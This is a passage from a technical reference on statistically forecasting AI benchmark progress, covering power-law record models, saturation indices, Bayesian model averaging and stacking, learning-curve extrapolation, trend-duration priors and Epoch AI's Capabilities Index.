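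| Improvement | ImageNet alone | Group average | Pooled | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8th (2.25% to 2.0%) | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 9th (to 1.54%) | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 10th (to 1.2%) | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 11th (to 0.98%) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The pooled forecasts come closest overall. Their medians for the four improvements add up to 0.45 logits, and the actual total was 0.84, but medians understate a total when a few improvements are much larger than the rest. The expected size of an improvement is about 1.8 times the median, which gives a pooled total of about 0.8 logits. Part of this agreement is luck. The group's parameters were also probably influenced by ImageNet records from the same years, and the later systems used extra training data.

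### What a fully Bayesian fit would add

Erdil and Sevilla's random-effects model is hierarchical, but they fitted it by maximum likelihood, which finds the single set of group-level values that makes the data most probable. Forecasts from this fit leave out the uncertainty in those values. A fully Bayesian version would put priors on the group averages, the variation between benchmarks and the scatter, and average its forecasts over the posterior.

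The difference matters most for the variation between exponents. Erdil and Sevilla fixed it at zero because the best-fitting value seemed to lie near zero and fixing it made the fitting more stable without making the predictions worse. Maximum likelihood often gives estimates near zero when each group has little data. The likelihood is then nearly flat near zero, so zero can fit best even though much larger values fit almost as well.

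Setting the variation to zero gives all 254 benchmarks the same exponent, which seems unlikely for such different tests. Erdil and Sevilla also fitted a version of the model to the first ten records in 25 speedrunning categories, where the standard deviation between exponents was 0.33. If benchmarks varied as much around −0.573, about one in ten would have an exponent below −1, the threshold for a finite limit, and the published fit could not identify them.

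A Bayesian analysis avoids the single value but needs a prior for the variation. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, recommends a uniform prior on the standard deviation between groups, or one from the half-t family when there are few groups. He warns that the inverse-gamma priors often described as noninformative can cause serious problems. With 254 benchmarks, this choice should have little influence on the variation in α, but it could have more on the variation in β, because the short series provide little information about β. The Epoch Capabilities Index, covered in a later section, also uses hierarchical priors.

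### Why −1 is the threshold

The connection between the exponent and a limit follows from adding up the improvements. Without the scatter, improvement t reduces the logit of the error by A × t^β, where A = e^α. After T improvements the total reduction is roughly

A × (T^(β+1) − 1) / (β + 1)

If β is above −1, the power β + 1 is positive, so the total grows without bound as T increases, the logit falls without limit, and the error approaches zero. If β is below −1, T^(β+1) shrinks to zero and the total approaches the finite value A/(−β − 1), so the error levels off above zero. At exactly −1, the total is A × log T, which also grows without bound, but very slowly. Erdil and Sevilla derive this for speedruns, using the logarithm of the time in place of the logit of the error.

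The next table, also calculated for this reference, starts from an error of 20% and assumes every improvement has its median size, with A = 0.213. It sums the improvements exactly instead of using the approximation.

| Exponent β | Error after 10 improvements | Error after 100 improvements | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.573 | 8.6% | 1.0% | 0% |
| −1 | 11.8% | 7.6% | 0% |
| −1.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% | 12.5% |

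No benchmark in the data had more than 13 improvements, so everything beyond the first column of errors is a long extrapolation.

### Were benchmarks far from saturation?

Because −0.573 is well above −1, Erdil and Sevilla inferred that machine learning benchmarks were "far from saturation", meaning that error rates were far from their floors. They also gave a reason not to extend the trend. They suspect that most benchmarks have a floor above zero. An exponent of about −0.5 cannot continue all the way to such a floor, so they expect the trend to change as scores approach it. They claim that the data up to 2021 showed no sign of that change.

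This is a reasonable description of the data, but the exponent is weak evidence about where the floors are. A floor hardly affects the improvements until the error comes near it, as the ImageNet contests showed, so an exponent estimated from a benchmark's first few records mostly reflects early progress.

The inference also depends on the power law. Under exponential decay, the improvements add up to a finite total, however slowly they shrink. If each is 10% smaller than the last, all the remaining improvements add up to ten times the next one. The exponential model predicted the held-back records almost as well as the power law, so the data give little reason to prefer a model in which no benchmark has a limit over one in which every benchmark does. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, a summary of the paper, presents the conclusion as conditional on power-law decay.

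Speedrunning provides a check because nobody can finish a game in zero seconds, so record times must have a limit above zero. The exponent fitted to the first ten records in each category was −1.30, which implies a limit. The exponent fitted to the first fifty was −0.93, which on average does not, so the additional records led to the wrong conclusion. Benchmark series are about as short as the ten-record speedrunning series, so the benchmark exponent of −0.57 could also change considerably with more records.

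Forecasting dates is also difficult, because t counts records, not years. With improvements of the expected size, a typical benchmark in this model needs about 20 of them to get from 20% error to 2%. That takes ten years if the record falls twice a year and forty if it falls every two years. Erdil and Sevilla modeled the waiting times for speedruns but not for benchmarks. Their forecasts of the speedrun record eight weeks ahead had a mean L² error of 3.17%, against 3.99% for a forecast of no change. If attempts came from a fixed distribution, the waits would also lengthen, by the record-time theorem in the previous section.

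Later progress on language-model tests supports the claim that there was room to improve, but it came in far larger steps than the model would suggest. The best score on MATH was 6.9% in the 2021 paper that introduced it, and by 2025 a model had scored 99.2% on Math-500, a 500-question version. A typical benchmark in the pooled model would need about 175 improvements to gain that much (7.4 logits), whereas Krakauer's series for MATH has nine records. The comparison is rough, since his series skips small records set by models outside his sample, and some of the gain may come from test questions leaking into training data. Still, the benchmarks of 2021 were evidently a poor reference group for the tests that followed.

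### How large the next improvement could be

Even if the average trend is right, the model cannot predict any single record precisely. The fitted residual variance on the logarithmic scale is 1.16, so the largest improvement in a 95% range is about 68 times the smallest. For ImageNet after 2017, when the record top-5 error was 2.25%, the range for the next record is roughly 0.8% to 2.2%, which covers almost any plausible improvement.

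This width allows for sudden jumps. Erdil and Sevilla estimate that about one record in fifty is an improvement ten times the size of recent ones. With the fitted variance, an improvement ten times the median has a probability of 1.6%, or about one in sixty. Such a jump would be unusual on any one benchmark, but the model predicts four among the next records on 254 benchmarks. Erdil and Sevilla also checked the model's forecast errors and found that about 2% of forecasts were off by a factor of at least 7.4, which is what normal scatter implies.

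In this model, the scatter is independent from one record to the next, so a large improvement doesn't help predict the next one. Erdil and Sevilla noticed a few lasting accelerations among the speedruns, but too few to test a model of them. Their model therefore gives a probability for a single large improvement but not for a lasting switch to faster progress.

### A regression across 60 language-model benchmarks

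Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, pooled benchmarks to find which kinds of test stop distinguishing between the best models. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest level the benchmark allows. If the scores cluster well below that level, they call it stagnated. New methods can revive a stagnated benchmark, and their conference slides, Akhtar and Reuel (2026), *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give the first version of the puzzle test ARC-AGI as an example.

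Their saturation index compares the gap between the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅ with the chance error in that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

index = e^(−R²)

Here n is the number of questions. An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the chance error. The usual formula for the chance error divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a few very large test sets do not dominate the results. On Math-500 the top five scores run from 98.2% to 99.2%, which gives R = 0.30 and an index of 0.92, which falls in the "very high" band.

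Dividing by √n strongly affects which band a benchmark falls into. With the usual formula, the index for Math-500 would be 0.14, or "low". Akhtar and colleagues tested this alternative and found that the ranking stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band. Their main result, that 29 of 60 text-based benchmarks show high or very high saturation, therefore depends heavily on the choice of formula.

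The index also measures only how closely scores cluster. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the top model is near the "ceiling" by definition. They describe LiveBench, a regularly updated test with an index of 0.99, as stagnated. Its best score is about 79%, well short of saturation by Krakauer's rule, which counts a benchmark as saturated once its record passes 90%.

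To explain the differences between benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues fitted a Bayesian regression of the index on age, test-set size, measures of popularity, whether the test data were public or private, answer format, and several features of how the questions were written. Age and size had the most consistent effects. Older benchmarks were more saturated, even after allowing for popularity, and those with larger test sets were less saturated. They attribute the age effect to repeated optimisation against a fixed test.

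Part of the size effect is built into the index, because n appears in its formula. If Math-500 had 5,000 questions and the same scores, its index would fall from 0.92 to 0.76. Larger tests do separate models better, so n belongs in the formula, but the regression coefficient is not independent evidence of this. The evidence that private test data give no protection is also weak, since only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private.

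The regression accounts for about 88% of the variation in the index (Bayesian R² of 0.884). Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen saturated benchmark above a randomly chosen unsaturated one, is about 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both figures appear to measure fit to the 60 benchmarks used to fit the model, because the paper describes no held-out benchmarks and reports the spread of the AUROC over posterior samples. With many explanatory variables and so few benchmarks, some of that fit is bound to be chance. In an ordinary regression on 60 points, fifteen columns of random numbers would explain a quarter of the variance on average.

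Akhtar and colleagues also compared the benchmarks at a single time, when the benchmarks' ages ranged from 1 to 114 months. The age effect is therefore a difference between older and newer benchmarks, which may also differ in other ways, such as difficulty. Forecasting when a particular benchmark will saturate would require the index for the same benchmarks at several dates, and the paper lists continuous leaderboard data as future work.

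## What the uncertainty intervals contain and leave out

The log-error line fitted to the ImageNet contest results gave a 95% interval for 2020 that missed the record error of 1.2%. The interval followed correctly from the model but covered only some of the ways a forecast can go wrong.

| Source of uncertainty | Meaning for the ImageNet line | In the credible interval for the trend? | In the posterior predictive interval? |
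|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The true level and slope may differ from the best fit | yes | yes |
| Scatter | A year's winner may land above or below the line | no | yes |
| Measurement error | A finite test gives every score some luck | no | only as part of the scatter |
| Choice of curve | The trend may not be straight in log error | no | no |
| Breaks | Progress may change speed after the last data point | no | no |

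For 2020, the credible interval for the trend line alone runs from 0.41% to 0.92%. In the wider predictive interval, uncertainty in the parameters accounts for 53% of the squared scale, and scatter around the line accounts for the other 47%. By 2022, the parameters' share is 65%.

Measurement error matters much more for small tests than for ImageNet. The chance error in the logarithm of an error rate is roughly 1/√w, where w is the number of wrong answers. An error of 2.25% on ImageNet's 50,000 images means 1,125 wrong answers and a chance error of about 3%, which is small beside the typical scatter of 16%. A model that scores 99.2% on a test of 500 questions gets four wrong, so its chance error is about 50%. A regression that gives every point the same scatter therefore makes the intervals too narrow for high scores on small tests. Leaked questions and disagreements about which results count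 are also measurement problems, but no formula covers them.

The choice of curve can affect the forecast more than all the uncertainty included in the interval, since the power law's median forecast for 2020 was more than three times the log-error line's.

### Why records look more precise than they are

The usual formulas assume that each data point has its own independent error. Records violate this assumption in several ways, and most of these violations make the intervals too narrow.

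A running maximum changes only when someone sets a new record. If a forecaster samples the record every month, the months without a new record repeat an old number, but the formula treats each repeat as new evidence. For example, entering each of the eight ImageNet contest results twelve times, as if they were monthly readings, leaves the fitted slope at −0.400 but shrinks its 95% interval from (−0.459 to −0.341) to (−0.412 to −0.388). The repeated entries make the interval about a fifth as wide without adding any information.

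Even without duplicates, neighbouring records can share errors. A lucky result keeps the record above the trend until the trend catches up, and later systems often build on the one that set the record. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of ρ, a long series of n points gives about as much information about its average level as n(1−ρ)/(1+ρ) independent points. With a correlation of 0.5, that is a third of the points, so the interval should be 1.7 times as wide. In the ImageNet fit, the correlation between neighbouring residuals is only 0.02, but with eight points its standard error is about 0.35, so a correlation of 0.5 is still possible.

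Keeping only the best scores overstates performance and makes the scores look more reliable than they are. Suppose five systems would each get 80% of all possible questions right, and each takes a 500-question test. Each score has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the scores are independent, the best of the five averages 82.1%, with a standard deviation of only 1.2 points. In practice the systems usually answer the same questions, so their scores tend to be too high or too low together, which reduces both effects.

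The record likelihood described earlier deals with the running maximum but still assumes that the attempts are independent.

### Averaging over curves

A forecaster who can't decide between curves can keep them all and weight their forecasts. If curve k has weight wₖ and gives the forecast p(y | Mₖ, data), the combined forecast is

p(y | data) = Σₖ wₖ × p(y | Mₖ, data)

If the forecast from curve k has mean μₖ and variance σₖ², the combined mean is μ̄ = Σₖ wₖμₖ and the combined variance is

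variance = Σₖ wₖσₖ² + Σₖ wₖ(μₖ − μ̄)²

The left-hand sum is the within-model variance, the average uncertainty in each curve's own forecast. The right-hand sum is the between-model variance, which comes from differences between the curves' forecasts. A forecaster who picks one curve sets the between-model variance to zero.

Suppose curve A gives a saturation date of 2028 with a standard deviation of one year and has a weight of 0.6, while curve B gives 2034 with a standard deviation of two years and has a weight of 0.4.

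- The combined mean is 0.6 × 2028 + 0.4 × 2034 = 2030.4.
- The within-model variance is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2.
- The between-model variance is 0.6 × 2.4² + 0.4 × 3.6² = 8.64.
- The total variance is 10.84, which is a standard deviation of 3.3 years.

Four-fifths of the variance comes from the disagreement between the curves. Assuming each curve's forecast is normal, the 95% interval runs from 2026.3 to 2037.1. The mean of 2030.4 is a poor summary because the combined forecast has two peaks and gives only a 3% probability to a date between 2030 and 2031. Reporting each curve's date and weight is more useful.

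The variance formula also fails if one of the curves never saturates, because the mean date is then infinite. On ImageNet, for example, the curve with the 2% error floor never falls below 1.5%. The forecaster can still average each curve's probability of saturation by 2030, by 2035 and so on.

### Posterior weights and stacking

Bayesian model averaging weights the curves by their posterior probabilities, as in the earlier comparison of three ImageNet floors:

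wₖ = p(data | Mₖ) × p(Mₖ) / Σⱼ p(data | Mⱼ) × p(Mⱼ)

The marginal likelihood p(data | Mₖ) is an average of the likelihood over the curve's prior, so it depends strongly on that prior's width. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a parameter whose estimate probably lies between −1 and 1 and whose normal prior has a scale of 10. Increasing the scale to 100 hardly changes the estimate but divides the model's posterior probability by about 10.

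In the saturation example, suppose curve A has an extra parameter, such as a ceiling, and the forecaster makes that parameter's prior ten times as wide. The weight of curve A falls from 60% to about 13%, and the mean saturation date moves from 2030.4 to 2033.2, even though the data and each curve's own forecast are unchanged.

Model averaging also assumes that one of the curves is true. As data accumulate, the weights settle on a single curve. Yao and colleagues point out that this happens even if all the curves are wrong, and that the weights then settle on the curve closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Nobody thinks that benchmark progress exactly follows a logistic or a Gompertz curve, so for benchmarks all the curves are normally wrong.

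Stacking chooses the weights that make the combined forecast predict best:

maximise (1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ × p(yᵢ | all data except yᵢ, Mₖ), with wₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ wₖ = 1

Stacking uses the same densities whose logs ELPD-LOO adds up for a single curve. In an invented example, two curves predict 20 points. Curve A gives a density of 0.8 to 12 of them and 0.2 to the other eight, and curve B does the opposite. Posterior weighting multiplies each curve's densities. The ratio of A's product to B's is 4¹²/4⁸ = 256 to 1, so A gets 99.6% of the weight. (This treats each density as a forecast of a point from the earlier ones, so that their product is the marginal likelihood.) Stacking gives A only 67%, because B predicts eight of the points much better.

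Based on simulations and real datasets, Yao and colleagues recommend stacking over model averaging when the true model is not among the candidates. Ideally, they would avoid weighting by building one larger model that contains the others as special cases. For example, the curve with an error floor contains the log-error line as the case where the floor is zero.

Stacking can only mix the forecasts it is given. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, repeats a caveat from Yao and colleagues that a weighted sum of forecasts cannot reproduce a true distribution that arose in some other way, such as from the sum of two random quantities. A mix of two smooth benchmark curves, for example, gives some probability to each curve but none to a trend that follows one until 2027 and then switches to the other.

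### Validation on the future only

Like ELPD-LOO, stacking on left-out points has the weakness that later results help to predict earlier ones. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) illustrates this with 2,000 simulated points from a series in which each value is 0.9 times the last plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. It concludes that leave-one-out validation does not measure how well the model forecasts. This is because predicting a missing point is easier when both its neighbours are known. The typical error in that case can be calculated as 0.74, compared with 1.0 for forecasting one step ahead and 2.15 for ten steps ahead.

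Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, recommend scoring a model only on points later than those used to fit it. The forecaster chooses a minimum number of points L, fits the model to the first L, and records the log probability density it gives to the next M points. Then the forecaster adds one point, refits and repeats:

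ELPD-LFO = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ₊₁, …, yᵢ₊ₘ | y₁, …, yᵢ), for i from L to N − M

Refitting can take a long time for large models, so Bürkner and colleagues reweight samples from an earlier posterior and refit only when the weights become unreliable. With eight records, the exact calculation is instant.

The next table, also calculated for this reference, gives the method's one-year-ahead forecasts for the ImageNet contests, with L = 4 and the same flat priors.

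| Year | Log-error line, median forecast | Power law, median forecast | Actual top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 8.9% | 11.6% | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 5.2% | 7.7% | 3.57% |
| 2016 | 2.8% | 4.8% | 2.99% |
| 2017 | 1.9% | 3.5% | 2.25% |
| ELPD-LFO (log scale) | −0.8 | −4.7 | |

The log-error line gave the actual result a higher density than the power law did in all four years, so stacking on these forecasts would give the line all the weight. The combined forecast for 2020 would still be 0.62%, about half the actual record. Leave-future-out validation keeps later data from influencing each forecast, but no validation on results up to 2017 can detect a slowdown that came afterwards. There may have been a hint of the slowdown, because the line was too pessimistic in 2014 and 2015 and slightly too optimistic in 2016 and 2017, though the last two misses are no larger than the usual scatter.

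The other limitation is the small number of tests. Eight contests allow four forecasts one year ahead but only two that cover three years. Bürkner and colleagues simulated series of 200 points and required at least 25 before the first forecast, which is more than any benchmark in this reference has.

### Methods from training curves

Researchers have much more experience extrapolating two other kinds of curve. A training curve shows a model's score during training, and a data-size curve shows its final score against the number of training examples. Like benchmark records, both usually rise and then level off.

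Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2014), in *Extrapolating Learning Curves of Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to stop unpromising training runs early. They collected the training curves of 800 networks on CIFAR-10, a test of small photographs, and chose ten families of rising curves. Bayesian model averaging often put nearly all its confidence in a single imperfect family, so they combined the families into one model:

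f(t) = Σₖ wₖ × fₖ(t | θₖ) + noise

Markov chain Monte Carlo samples the weights, the parameters of every curve family and the noise level together. The model is a weighted sum of the curves, whereas stacking mixes their forecast distributions. Adding a curve that levels off early to one that levels off late, with weights, gives a curve in between, so the forecast distribution need not have two peaks.

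The intervals were still too narrow. In the workshop paper, only 30% of the final scores fell inside the 90% interval, and 59% fell below it. (The paper prints these shares as 0.30% and 0.59%, evidently by mistake.) Domhan and colleagues' poster of the same title gives better figures, which depend strongly on how much of the curve the model had seen:

| Share of the curve seen | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
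|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final scores inside the 90% interval | 43% | 49% | 62% | 80% | 91% |
| Root mean squared error of the forecast | 0.082 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.011 |

Most of the misses were overestimates, because the model did not fully capture how training curves flatten. Domhan and colleagues accepted this, since an overestimate only lets a poor run continue longer, while an underestimate can stop a good one. A benchmark forecaster has no such reason to prefer one kind of error.

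The full version of the method in *Speeding up Automatic Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter, 2015) used 11 families of curves and a prior that rules out curves ending below their starting point. Stopping runs that had a 95% predicted probability of not beating the best result so far cut the average search on one task from 40 hours to 18 without making the result worse. Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter did not report how often their uncertainty intervals contained the actual results.

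Markov chain Monte Carlo takes up to a minute or two per curve with these models. In 2023, Adriaensen, Rakotoarison and colleagues replaced it with a neural network in *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. They drew ten million artificial curves from a prior, hid the later part of each, and trained the network to predict the hidden part. Given the start of a new curve, the network outputs an approximate posterior predictive distribution in a single step.

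With 10% of the curve visible, the network's average log-likelihood was 1.76, against 1.64 for the best Markov chain run, so it gave the true values about 12% more probability density. It took 0.05 seconds per curve, while the Markov chain run took 103 seconds. This test used curves drawn from the prior, so it measures how well the network approximates the Bayesian answer, not whether the prior is realistic. On 20,000 real training curves, the network did about as well as Markov chain Monte Carlo or better in most comparisons. But in one of the four collections, whose curves bend in a way that the prior does not include, using the network's forecasts to stop runs early failed on all three tasks.

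Harvey, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets*, extrapolated data-size curves for medical images. They fitted their model to five training sets of 60 to 360 images and forecast the score with up to 20,000. The model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves in which scores at similar sizes are correlated. Its average curve is a power law with a ceiling:

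m(x) = (1 − ε) − θ₁ × x^θ₂, with θ₂ between −1 and 0

Here x is the number of training images and ε is the distance between the ceiling and a perfect score. The model treats the measured score at each training set size as a hidden true score plus test noise, which separates measurement error from uncertainty about the curve.

At 20,000 images, the power law's 95% interval contained all the measured scores on six of seven tasks and 49% of them on the seventh. When Harvey and colleagues replaced the power law with an arctan curve, which levels off sooner, coverage was close to 0% on two tasks. Without priors on the noise, the ceiling and the size of deviations from the curve, the power law's coverage fell to 55%, 15% and 0% on three tasks. These priors also explain much of the interval's width. Far from the data, the correlation with the data disappears, and the width depends on a prior that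 Harvey and colleagues set according to the distance between the best score so far and 100%. The seven tasks are a small sample, and the 100 measurements on each don't enlarge it because they repeat the same experiment.

The most recent of these methods allows for breaks. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) forecasts how error falls as models or datasets grow, using a network trained on 1.6 million artificial curves. Some of the curves have up to three breaks, and some have a stretch where performance gets worse before it improves. On image tasks, the network's average error on a logarithmic scale was 0.028, against 0.041 for the best conventional fit, and its log-likelihood was 3.33, against 3.02 for the best Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) version. Its probabilities matched the observed frequencies better than those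 of the other methods on three of four groups of tasks, but on the image tasks a simpler curve fitted with MCMC was better calibrated.

Lee and colleagues chose not to train the network to expect further breaks on a curve that is already improving. They argue that almost anything could happen, so allowing for it would make the intervals too wide to be useful. Their intervals therefore allow for breaks that have already happened but leave out new ones.

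Benchmark forecasters could use all these methods, but they have far less data. The ImageNet contests provide eight points. Domhan and colleagues' curves ran for up to 285 passes over the training data, so the first tenth of a full run contains about 28 points, and even with that much data their 90% intervals contained only 43% of the outcomes. They also had 800 complete curves to check their method on, and Adriaensen and colleagues had 20,000. Forecasters can't produce more histories of image recognition the way researchers can produce more training curves by retraining a network with different settings. A training curve also comes from one system under fixed conditions, while a series of benchmark records can move from one kind of system to another, as ImageNet's did in 2012.

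### How long a trend lasts

A forecaster can put a prior on how long trends last even if the data cannot show when a trend will break. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post about AI progress, does this with Lindy's law, the rule that a process will probably continue for about as long as it has lasted. The post recommends the rule only as a default for a forecaster who does not understand what drives the trend.

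The rule follows from assuming that the forecaster sees the trend at a random moment of its life. If the trend will last T years in total and its present age is a, then a/T is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With a prior density for T proportional to 1/T, which favours no particular time scale, the posterior is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1:

P(T > t) = a/t, for t greater than a

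The probability that the trend ends within the next r years is therefore

P(ends within r years) = 1 − a/(a + r) = r/(a + r)

A trend that is seven years old has a 2/9 (22%) probability of ending within two years and a 50% probability of ending within seven, so its median remaining duration is seven years. The post says the trend should continue for seven more years "on average", but this is true only of the median. With an exponent of 1, the mean is infinite because a few trends last extremely long.

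The choice of prior matters a great deal. If the prior density is proportional to 1/T², which makes short trends more likely, the probability of a trend lasting beyond t becomes (a/t)². The mean remaining time is then seven years, but the median is only 2.9. The start date matters at least as much. The post says AI has improved dramatically since at least 2017, but that most people date the "scaling era" from 2019. The table also includes 2012, when a deep network first won ImageNet, and 2024, for a hypothetical new trend that started with reasoning models.

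| Start of trend | Age in 2026 | Exponent 1: ends within 2 years | Exponent 1: median years left | Exponent 2: ends within 2 years | Exponent 2: median years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 | 13% | 14 | 23% | 5.8 |
| 2017 | 9 | 18% | 9 | 33% | 3.7 |
| 2019 | 7 | 22% | 7 | 40% | 2.9 |
| 2024 | 2 | 50% | 2 | 75% | 0.8 |

The probability of a break within two years ranges from 13% to 75%, depending on two choices that benchmark scores cannot settle. The post also expresses doubt about what a Pareto distribution means for AI. The assumption that the trend is observed at a random moment is questionable too, because people tend to ask how long a trend will last once it has become conspicuous. Most of the post's examples show forecasters who expected a trend to flatten too early, such as those who kept predicting a slowdown in solar power, though the post also describes airspeed records,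 which did level off. These striking cases do not show how often trends of a given age continue.

A rough allowance for breaks in a trend is better than none. In 2017 the ImageNet contest trend was seven years old. The log-error line reaches 1.2% about 1.3 years after the 2017 contest, so if progress stopped completely before then, the 2020 error would be above 1.2%. If the trend's remaining life followed a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, the probability of such a break would be 1.3/8.3, or about 16%. The original forecast put the probability of an error of 1.2% or more at 1.3%. A partial slowdown would raise that probability by less than a complete stop. Breaks can also speed progress up, as in 2012, so a forecaster who allows for them has to widen the interval in both directions.

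## Extrapolating a common ability scale

Benchmark series are short mainly because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. This leaves a forecaster with a few record scores and a ceiling to guess. One alternative is to extrapolate general ability instead of scores. The forecaster uses results on many benchmarks to estimate a single ability number for each AI system, extends the trend in ability, and converts the result back into a score on the benchmark of interest. Because the ability scale has no ceiling, old and new benchmarks can contribute to one long series.

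The method comes from item response theory, which specialists in educational testing developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

On the logit scale, a system's score is a straight-line function of its ability, logit(score) = α(C − D), where C is the system's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A system whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

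The slope of a benchmark's score against ability depends on its mix of questions. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives the example of a 1,000-question test, which is very sensitive over a narrow range of ability if the questions are about equally hard, and less sensitive over a wide range if their difficulty varies widely. The paper also treats a benchmark as more sensitive to some skills than others, which a single ability scale cannot represent.

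An invented example shows how the formula links systems that never took the same test. System X scores 50% on benchmark A, and system Y scores 80% on benchmark B. System Z took both and scored 88% on A and 50% on B. Suppose both slopes are 0.1. The logit of 88% is 2.0, so Z is 2.0/0.1 = 20 points above X. The logit of 80% is 1.4, so Y is 14 points above Z and 34 above X. The formula predicts that Y would score 97% on A. In practice the slopes are also unknown, so the forecaster estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together.

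### From least squares to a Bayesian index

Epoch AI publishes its estimates as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the original method, a least-squares fit to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit penalizes large parameter values. Least squares corresponds to assuming normally distributed noise, and the penalty corresponds to a normal prior, so the method finds the peak of a posterior distribution but does not estimate its width.

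In November 2026 Epoch AI moved the index to a fully Bayesian model. Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry announced the change on 4 November in *Updating the Epoch Capabilities Index methodology to use a Bayesian model*. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models as the reasons. The table compares the paper's method with the one in Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

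| | Least-squares version | Bayesian version |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the fit | one best value per parameter | a posterior sample of all parameters |
| Noise in the scores | same size at every score | smaller near 0% and 100%, different for each benchmark |
| Uncertainty of an ability | how far it can move before the fitting error rises by 5% | 90% credible interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile |
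| What fixes the raw scale | one benchmark, WinoGrande, has difficulty 0 and slope 1 | difficulties sum to zero and slopes have a geometric mean of 1 |
| Models included | scores on more than three benchmarks | at least four scores between 10% and 90% |

The scale needs a fixed origin and unit because the scores don't determine them. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving every slope.

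The Bayesian version gives each score a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. With μ for the expected score and s for the benchmark's noise level, the distribution is

score ~ Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν), with ν = (1 − 4s²) / (4s²)

The beta distribution's standard deviation is 2s√(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the expected score. If s is 0.1, then ν is 24 and the standard deviation is 10 points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. A five-point miss is therefore unremarkable near 50% but strong evidence against the expected score near 99%, whereas least squares weights both misses equally. The beta distribution cannot produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI first moves such scores to 0.001 or 0.999.

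The priors for ability and difficulty are uniform from −50 to 50 on the raw scale. The slopes and noise levels have hierarchical priors, as in the pooled models described earlier. The log slopes are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation whose prior median is 0.5. At that value, 95% of slopes lie between 0.38 and 2.7 times the typical slope.

Epoch AI samples the posterior with PyMC. Ability, difficulty and slope are strongly correlated, because a higher ability can fit the same scores if the difficulty rises with it. With default settings, the sampler needs about 12,000 draws per chain. Epoch AI now runs a short pilot to estimate the correlations, and 1,000 draws per chain are then normally enough. This saves time without changing the results.

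Finally, Epoch AI rescales every draw so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. These two abilities have no uncertainty, and every other interval describes a position relative to them. GPT-5 came out 13.6 months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rescaling fixes the average pace between them at 17.7 points a year. Any trend, such as "14 points a year", is therefore relative to the gap between these two models.

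Direct comparisons between models rely on posterior draws, because separate intervals don't show how the errors in the two ability estimates are correlated. In a September 2026 table that Epoch AI produced with the older method, GPT-5.5 Pro has an ability of 161.7 and Claude Fable 5 has 162.5, with 90% intervals about six points wide. The probability that Claude Fable 5 is stronger would be about 61% if the two errors were independent and about 74% if their correlation were 0.8. With posterior draws, a forecaster can estimate this probability by counting the share in which Claude Fable 5 is ahead.

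### Converting ability into scores and dates

To show the effect of the slope, Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML tests machine learning on unusual data, and ARC-AGI is the puzzle test mentioned earlier. The last column of the table is this reference's own calculation, which assumes a rate of 14 points a year.

| Benchmark | Slope | Expected score at ability 140 | Expected score at ability 150 | Points from 20% to 80% | Time from 20% to 80% |
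|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 72% | about 13 | 11 months |
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 59% | about 35 | 2.5 years |

The logit of 20% is −1.39 and the logit of 80% is 1.39, so the climb covers 2.77 logits. Dividing by the slope gives the ability points required, and dividing again by the yearly gain r gives the time:

years from 20% to 80% = 2.77 / (α × r)

According to Epoch AI's latest published rate, from 1 September 2026, the best ability has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (systems trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. At that slower pace, the climb would take 2.2 years on ARC-AGI and 5.8 years on WeirdML, so the forecast depends as much on the rate as on the slope.

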